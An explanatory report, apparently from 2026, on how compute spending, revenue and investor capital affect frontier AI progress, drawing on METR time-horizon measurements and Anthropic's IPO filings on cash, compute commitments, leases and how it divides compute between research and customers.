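# How Money, Customers and Investors Affect the Pace of Frontier AI Progress, and What That Does to Detecting AI-Generated Content

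## The question and the measures used to answer it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A single general-purpose model can write a program, summarise a contract and answer a question in chemistry. The best-known frontier models are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Models fall behind the frontier quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023 and is now far behind it. Ability also rises unevenly across tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes performance as "jagged" because leading systems write code and answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

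Building and running these models takes compute, which means either computing work, counted in operations (FLOP), or the chips and data centres that supply it. Developers use compute for research, serving customers and safety work. Research compute goes into experiments and training models, and training compute is the part of it that produces one finished model. Serving customers takes inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. These uses overlap. When a researcher has a coding agent (a model that works through a programming task by itself, in many steps) write an experiment, the chips are doing inference for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of such agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September.

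Money might speed up AI progress by buying compute, which makes models better directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through more experiments. Better models bring in customers, who bring in revenue and perhaps useful data, which go into the next model. Investors can fund this before there is any revenue because they expect it to come. Any of these effects may turn out weak. For example, chips can arrive late, and customers can use up chips that researchers wanted. Apart from buying compute, algorithmic progress also contributes a lot. It is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If a developer doubles its training compute while better methods halve the compute it needs, its effective compute quadruples.

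The same growth might make AI-generated text, images, sound and video harder to detect, because better models could leave fewer traces that distinguish their output from human work. More users could also produce more of this content, in more styles and more often mixed with human work, which would make AI use harder to detect from the content alone.

### METR's time horizon

Judging whether progress has become faster requires a measure of progress. The most widely cited one is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The success rate here is 50% unless stated otherwise.

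METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. The model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

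p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes. The parameter a reflects how able the model is, and b reflects how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which a − b·log₂ t equals zero, so t = 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the t at which the same expression equals ln 4 (about 1.39), and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

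A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. It is often misread as the time the model works alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

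METR (2026) revised the series in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The new figures were 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to a fifth. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

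The series' measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. In the January figures, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 per year. The round number commonly used for the recent doubling time is four months, which is between the two faster estimates.

The 16-hour warning is needed because METR can locate the point at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough tasks. METR's January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them; the times for the rest were estimates. If a model solves nearly every task, its halfway point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate of that point depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Even Opus 4.5, whose halfway point was well within the range of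 task lengths, had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

Outside reanalyses suggest that the growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another shifts them by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

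*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may come from the way horizons are measured.

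### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI, uses a broader measure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* scores that OpenAI model at 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

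An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so a conversion is useful. Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the usual reading of METR's chart. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the rule of thumb came from models that already had both scores. Under this conversion, a steady yearly gain in ECI points corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

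Neither measure includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An index built from public releases tracks the frontier available to customers, which is some months behind the one developers work with.

### Readings from November 2026

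In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times. The newsletter writer thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public releases alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

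There is good reason not to read 1.9 as the speed of the whole field. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can do little to test any of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

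Agents score lower on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. These rates improved quickly but are much lower than a 16-hour horizon would suggest. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success at about 16 minutes of human work inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and at about nine minutes inside Google. Horizons derived from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some gap was likely, because METR's times describe a newcomer to a project, who may need far longer than an expert who knows it well. Naam allows up to a tenfold difference for this. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, and it mainly weakens the case for using the horizon to predict what an agent will do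 in an office. It matters less when the horizon is used to compare one date with another, though Naam also disputes the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

METR has started to extend its measure of AI capabilities. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The second half of the update's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less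 well than people did. Gains have come fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a single figure for progress is skewed towards the kinds of work that are easiest to train on.

### A better model, a faster rate, a constant budget

"Does more money speed up AI?" can mean at least three things: whether a developer with more money gets a better model at a given date, whether more money makes models improve faster, and whether the present pace would hold if spending stopped growing.

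A toy model keeps these apart. Let a model's score S rise by k points with every doubling of effective compute E, so that S = k·log₂ E. Effective compute is training compute times the gain from better methods, so the score rises each year by

k × (doublings of training compute + doublings from better methods).

As an invented example, if k is 3 points per doubling, training compute doubles three times a year, and better methods contribute the equivalent of two more doublings, the score rises by 15 points a year. If one developer spends enough to have twice another's training compute at every date, its models always score 3 points higher but still improve by 15 points a year. To reach 30 points a year by increasing compute faster, with the same gains from methods, it would need eight doublings of training compute a year instead of three. If it stopped increasing its training compute, its models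 would improve by only the 6 points a year that come from better methods.

The weak assumption in this arithmetic is that methods improve at the same rate however much a developer spends. Better methods come from research, which needs compute and staff. A frozen budget might therefore slow improvement, or AI agents might speed it up.

Evidence about why progress sped up is easily mistaken for evidence about what drives progress overall. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth of training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's rate of progress. Growing compute could still have accounted for a large part of that rate both before and after October 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam reports, find that a faster pace of spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came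 from AI. Their view and METR's may be partly compatible, because spending also covers research compute, staff and data, which training compute does not include.

For constant spending, the closest thing to evidence is an argument about reallocating compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, put the growth of the horizon at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It based this prediction on the limited room to expand reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success. While reinforcement learning uses a very small share of the compute budget, a developer can increase it many times over without spending more in total. Once it uses a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. METR's figures for Anthropic showed no such slowdown by October 2026. Infobae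 reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in methods, compute or data over the following 12 months, though METR had little confidence in that finding. That forecast, too, is for a company whose inputs keep growing, so it doesn't show what would happen if the budget were frozen.

### Why correlation settles little

Spending, revenue and capability have all risen steeply since 2023, but that does not show that spending caused the rise in capability. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will fall close to a straight line on a log-log plot, whether the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or they are unrelated. With a few dozen frontier models, all from the same short period, the fit of such a line is poor evidence for any of these.

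Causation also runs in both directions. A better model wins customers, which raises revenue. Investors put in more money when they see or expect a good model, so capital can arrive before the capability it seems to have caused. Capability can raise research spending directly. OpenAI's researchers spent more on agents as agents became more useful, and when OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

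AI now contributes to AI research, which makes it hard to separate progress due to money from progress due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's estimate of the acceleration, with its guess that perhaps 80% of it comes from AI, and infers that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. METR attached great uncertainty to the 80%. Even if it is right, somebody has to pay for the chips that run the AI assistants, so the split doesn't show how much of the gain a company with less money could have had.

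Stronger evidence would come from cases where money or chips changed for reasons unrelated to how good the models were. For example, a data centre might open a year late because of a power connection, or a government might cut off a developer's chip supply. Comparing developers at the same date also helps because it removes the trend they share, but the richer company may be richer because its earlier models were better.

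## Raising capital and turning it into working chips

Frontier developers mostly rent their chips. A cloud company or a specially created financing company buys the hardware, and the developer pays to use it over several years. Anthropic gives the clearest view of this arrangement because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public.

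Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Of that, $112.4 billion was cash and cash equivalents and the rest was short-term investments. About half of the total came from a share sale in late May that raised $65 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

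Customers' payments more than covered that bill. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the half-year, while Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment. Anthropic noted that some of the cash inflow reflected the timing of receipts and payments. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in its lifetime and still had $131 billion on hand. By June, Anthropic had turned little of its investors' money into chips, but having that money meant suppliers could trust it with very large orders.

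The orders are so large because of the cost of training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing about 2.4-fold. Cost rises more slowly partly because newer chips do more work per dollar. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive run would rise from $100 million to about $1.4 billion in three years. Anthropic's total compute bill grew 3.8-fold in one year, though it also includes the chips that serve customers.

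### Shares, notes and leases

Selling shares brings in money that a company never has to repay. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold, including 147 million that the banks running the sale bought under an option. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) puts the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers of chips, chip parts or cloud computing, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. In total, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees. Lower figures from the first day of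 trading, such as the $107 billion in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), predate the banks' use of their option.

Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June and could issue up to $77 billion more. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, relaying Fortune's reporting, divides the $77 billion into $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Anthropic can use the Broadcom notes, which normally carry 9% interest, to pay rent on chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. The credit would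 therefore become more expensive when Anthropic needed it most. Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line from banks led by Morgan Stanley.

The notes also account for most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. As the company's valuation rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss. This non-cash loss was $72.4 billion, including similar instruments.

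Leasing lets Anthropic use chips without borrowing the money to buy them. Banks and investment firms lend to a new company, which buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first deal, Big Sky, raised $35 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentator's newsletter, Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. On 26 October Broadcom announced a second deal, for $63 billion, financed by Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone, with deliveries from 2027.

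If the equipment in the second deal sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom's guarantee covers the difference. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion. The guaranteed level would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. The most Broadcom could have to pay is about $43 billion. The resale price is a worry because the chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips designed by Google that far fewer companies use than Nvidia's. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA makes this point, and the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh adds that such guarantees protect individual lenders while concentrating risk elsewhere in the financial system.

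In a cloud contract, the provider owns the chips and usually the building. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, so renting moves most of the capital spending to the provider. The sums strain even large technology companies. Hindustan Times reports that in the week of Anthropic's filing, SpaceX took on an equipment lease of about $40 billion and Meta sought up to $95 billion in new funding. OpenAI expects to share the $500 billion budget for Stargate, its best-known building plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

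Providers protect themselves by making the developer pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay any shortfall, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its contract with SpaceX's AI unit, worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, is easier to exit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027.

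Anthropic is also taking on more hardware itself through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases or buys chips and installs them in data centres that other companies own and run. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* predicts that this will hold down running costs but use up much of the cash that Anthropic would otherwise generate. Anthropic's tiny equipment budget in early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its later spending.

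### What the commitment totals count

A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity in the future. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, partly because it kept signing contracts and partly because reporters counted different things. Anthropic left its own total blank in the October prospectus and supplied it in amended filings in November. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cover the amended filings.

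| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hindustan Times | Agreements of one to 20 years signed since the end of 2025 |
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Deals with six partners in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | The $417 billion plus TPU capacity for delivery in 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts, 70% of their value non-cancellable |
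| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the prospectus, mixing minimums, upper limits and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | The Standard | Anthropic's own total, early November |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | Anthropic's own total on 10 November: purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045 |

The parts that CNA lists add up to roughly the $518 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Broadcom leases account for about $414 billion, which is the 80% that Anthropic must pay regardless of use. The rest is the cancellable SpaceX contract, then worth up to $84.5 billion, and an order of about $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. UA.News dates the agreements behind the $417 billion to before the end of 2025, while Hindustan Times, relaying Bloomberg, dates them to after it. The later date fits better, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about $55 billion in purchase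 commitments and about $50 billion in leases that it had signed but that had not started.

Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is larger than any outsider's tally. The named deals come to about $637 billion, excluding the AMD order and the later TPU capacity, which have no fixed price. At least $250 billion must therefore be in contracts that the prospectus doesn't name. Much of that is probably long data centre leases, since the named contracts end by 2036 and the total runs to 2045. The total excludes deals without fixed dollar commitments. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists $150–175 billion of these, which would take the sum past $1 trillion.

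Anthropic's total is spread over two decades, and only $70.7 billion of it falls due in the year to September 2027, so it is a poor guide to how many chips the company will have soon. The $70.7 billion is still a steep rise from the third quarter of 2026, when compute cost Anthropic about $9.8 billion, or $39 billion at an annual rate.

### The delay between paying and using

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In October 2025, for example, it agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google* reported that the deal would bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online by the end of 2026. If Anthropic spent its flotation money on new orders with the same lead time, the chips would start working between late 2027 and mid-2028,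 and models trained on them would follow after additional months of training and testing.

Much of the money from Anthropic's flotation will go to capacity it had already ordered. Anthropic signed nearly all of its commitments before selling shares to the public, partly because it could expect to raise the money. Investors' confidence can therefore affect the supply of chips a year or more before their cash does.

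Because of this delay, comparing one year's fundraising with the same year's progress is misleading. The compute Anthropic used in 2026 came largely from contracts it signed in 2024 and 2025, when it was a much smaller company. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because sales surged while the amount of compute was already fixed.

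A developer can shorten the wait by paying more to rent chips that are already installed. Anthropic signed its SpaceX agreements between May and October 2026 and expected the full capacity by December. It also bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, when customers wanted more than it could serve. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter, and Anthropic said the short-term purchases were one reason its revenue per dollar of compute fell.

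### The danger of misjudging demand

Companies that order chips this far ahead have to guess how many customers they will have when the chips arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in early 2026 that if his growth forecast were off by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". For example, a hypothetical company with $10 billion in revenue expects tenfold growth, to $100 billion, and orders $60 billion of compute for the following year. Compute takes 60% of its revenue if the forecast is right, but if revenue grows only fivefold, to $50 billion, the company can't pay for the compute, let alone its staff.

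Anthropic's growth has slowed towards the lower of Amodei's two rates. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, and four quarters of growth at that pace would multiply it by about 4.6. The slowdown doesn't put the company in immediate danger. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is close to a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had about $132 billion at the end of September, and the flotation brings that to roughly $250 billion before fees.

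The years after that are harder, with about $378 billion of the slightly earlier $895.4 billion total falling due between October 2027 and the end of 2030. That is around $116 billion a year, before any new contracts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending, and that it could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. Anthropic has some flexibility because it can cancel the SpaceX contract.

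A developer that orders too little compute loses customers, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, but one that orders too much can go out of business. A careful developer will therefore order less than its optimistic forecast would justify. A large cash reserve lets it order closer to that forecast, because it can survive a bad year. This is probably the main way Anthropic's unspent billions speed up its progress.

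### Limits that money doesn't quickly remove

Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026 despite having more than $130 billion in the bank. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were unwilling to supply all the capacity it wanted, partly because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic told investors that compute availability would be the main limit on future demand for AI. A company selling shares has good reason to say that demand exceeds supply, but Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term capacity supports the claim.

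When chips are scarce, a richer developer can outbid a poorer one for the available supply. This speeds up the winner and slows the loser, so the field as a whole speeds up much less than the winner does. Faster progress for everyone requires more chips and more places to run them.

An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside its processor, and a manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two into a single unit. If memory or packaging capacity runs short, finished processors have to wait, and few companies can provide either at the required standard. Two such companies were among the private buyers of Anthropic's shares: Micron, which makes memory, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures and packages processors. Their investment does not speed up factory construction, and Anthropic lists shortages of chips and data-centre equipment as a risk in its prospectus.

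Electricity is another limit. A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the local grid may need new lines or power stations before the data centre can connect. Cape Fear Advisors describes a 20-year lease from the data-centre company TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with the capacity arriving in stages across 2027 and 2028. Anthropic says that permits, lawsuits and supply problems delay power connections.

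On 18 June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to bring new generation online. Observer cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not confirm, that Anthropic committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators in late September. On-site generators can power a data centre before its grid connection is ready, so money helps with grid delays. It helps less with public opposition. Data centres became a contentious issue in the November midterm elections, and technology shares fell afterwards as investors expected the new Congress to be stricter.

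### The autumn fall in AI shares

Share prices in AI companies had begun to fall before the elections. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, lost more than 30% of their value in October as investors worried about debt and the cost of expansion. By 19 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main US indexes hit seven-month lows that day over doubts about AI.

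The largest developers could still raise money. Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range while the market was falling towards those lows, and they ended the first day at about $97. Broadcom's $63 billion lease deal came in late October, during the same decline. By early November, OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it has postponed its own stock market listing until 2027. Investors did become more demanding on price. The Standard reports that some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed its finances at an investor event. The cut may owe more to those disclosures than to the wider market.

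The companies that borrow to buy chips and then rent them out are more exposed. When their shares fall, selling new ones raises less money, and lenders are likely to charge more interest. Anthropic depends on such companies for some of its future capacity, with contracts worth up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, two smaller cloud providers. It warned in its November filing that it could lose contracted capacity if partners can't raise the money to buy the chips. Even a developer with plenty of cash could therefore fail to get the chips it ordered.

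## Revenue as a source of research money and a rival for chips

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Customers' payments can fund experiments, training runs and staff, but answering their requests occupies chips that researchers could have used. Requests take up chips immediately, while most chips bought with customers' money arrive 12 to 18 months later because developers order so far ahead.

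Customers increase a developer's research compute only if they let it buy more extra compute than it uses to serve them. Suppose a developer without customers could afford 100 units of compute and used them all for research. With customers it can afford C units, partly because investors put in more when they see sales, and it uses a share s of the total to serve those customers. Research gets (1 − s) × C, which is more than 100 only if C is more than 100 / (1 − s). C has to reach 137 if serving takes 27% of the compute, and about 179 if it takes 44%.

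### How Anthropic divides its compute

Those two percentages are Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The table separates the figures Anthropic filed from estimates and calculations.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
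| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed, as "cost of revenue" |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
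| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Calculated |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | Calculated |

The customers' share is an upper limit because the cost of revenue may include items other than compute. Adding the estimate for free access puts all outside users at no more than 49% of compute in 2025 and 34% in 2026. The rest includes inference for Anthropic's own staff as well as training. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much compute this internal use takes.

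Revenue per dollar of compute is the product of two things:

revenue per dollar of serving × serving's share of compute.

For the first half of 2025 that is $1.14 × 43.8%, or $0.50. For the first half of 2026 it is $6.84 × 26.6%, or $1.82. All of the improvement came from serving customers more profitably, which more than offset the fall in serving's share of compute.

Cheaper inference explains some of the rise in revenue per serving dollar. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task for customers by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that it had kept its profit margins, which would require its own costs to fall too. But a shortage of chips probably also raised the figure. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so its chips were busy and it spent less on serving than it would have with enough chips to meet demand.

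Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to about $1.72 in the third, still far above the figure of about $0.67 a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on third-quarter 2025 revenue of $1.38 billion, reported in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and compute spending of about $2.05 billion, implied by Financial Express' nine-month figures.

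Anthropic's compute spending rose by roughly $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, less than the $5 billion it spent on short-term capacity. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic blamed this capacity for most of its swing from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. That explanation is incomplete, because the company also booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, which is larger than the $1.5 billion swing. Adjusted operating income rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%.

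### Who paid for the research

In early 2025, investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research. Six months of sales left the company with $140 million after the cost of serving customers, and about $23 million after marketing and fees to partners such as cloud resellers. Its compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion.

A year later, customers could cover that bill. Over six months, Anthropic kept about $10.7 billion after serving costs, marketing and partner fees, and spent roughly $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Salaries and other research costs came on top. A calculation in *Anthropic's S-1*, from the company-finance newsletter OnlyCFO, implies total research and development spending of about $9.7 billion. Customers covered that too, with around $1 billion left over, but general overheads exceeded that, so the company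 made an operating loss of about $0.7 billion.

The change matters for the pace of progress because research paid for by customers doesn't depend on investors' confidence. If the fall in AI shares had come in early 2025, Anthropic would have had to cut research or find other backers. By mid-2026 it could have kept up its existing level of research from sales alone, but not its expansion, because the commitments it has signed depend on far more revenue than it had.

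OpenAI's 2025 accounts resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI has not published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 of costs for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $3.00 for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and $1.04 in the same months of 2026. So both companies relied heavily on investors in 2025, and OpenAI's finances may look quite different in 2026.

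The reported OpenAI figures don't separate research from serving. About half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors, which suggests that compute dominated OpenAI's costs too. OpenAI's $60.4 billion net loss is a poor guide to its research spending, because roughly $40 billion of it came from non-operating accounting charges, the kind that produced most of Anthropic's net loss.

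### What gives way when chips run short

Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. It told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If both statements are accurate, each extra chip used for research leaves one fewer for paying customers, at least until new capacity arrives. The chips aren't perfectly interchangeable, though. Anthropic also warned that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly, as might happen with data centres designed for training.

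Competition between research and customers for chips became severe in early 2026, when sales grew much faster than planned. In October 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's base case for 2026 was a revenue run rate of $20 billion and its target was $26 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the actual run rate at $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

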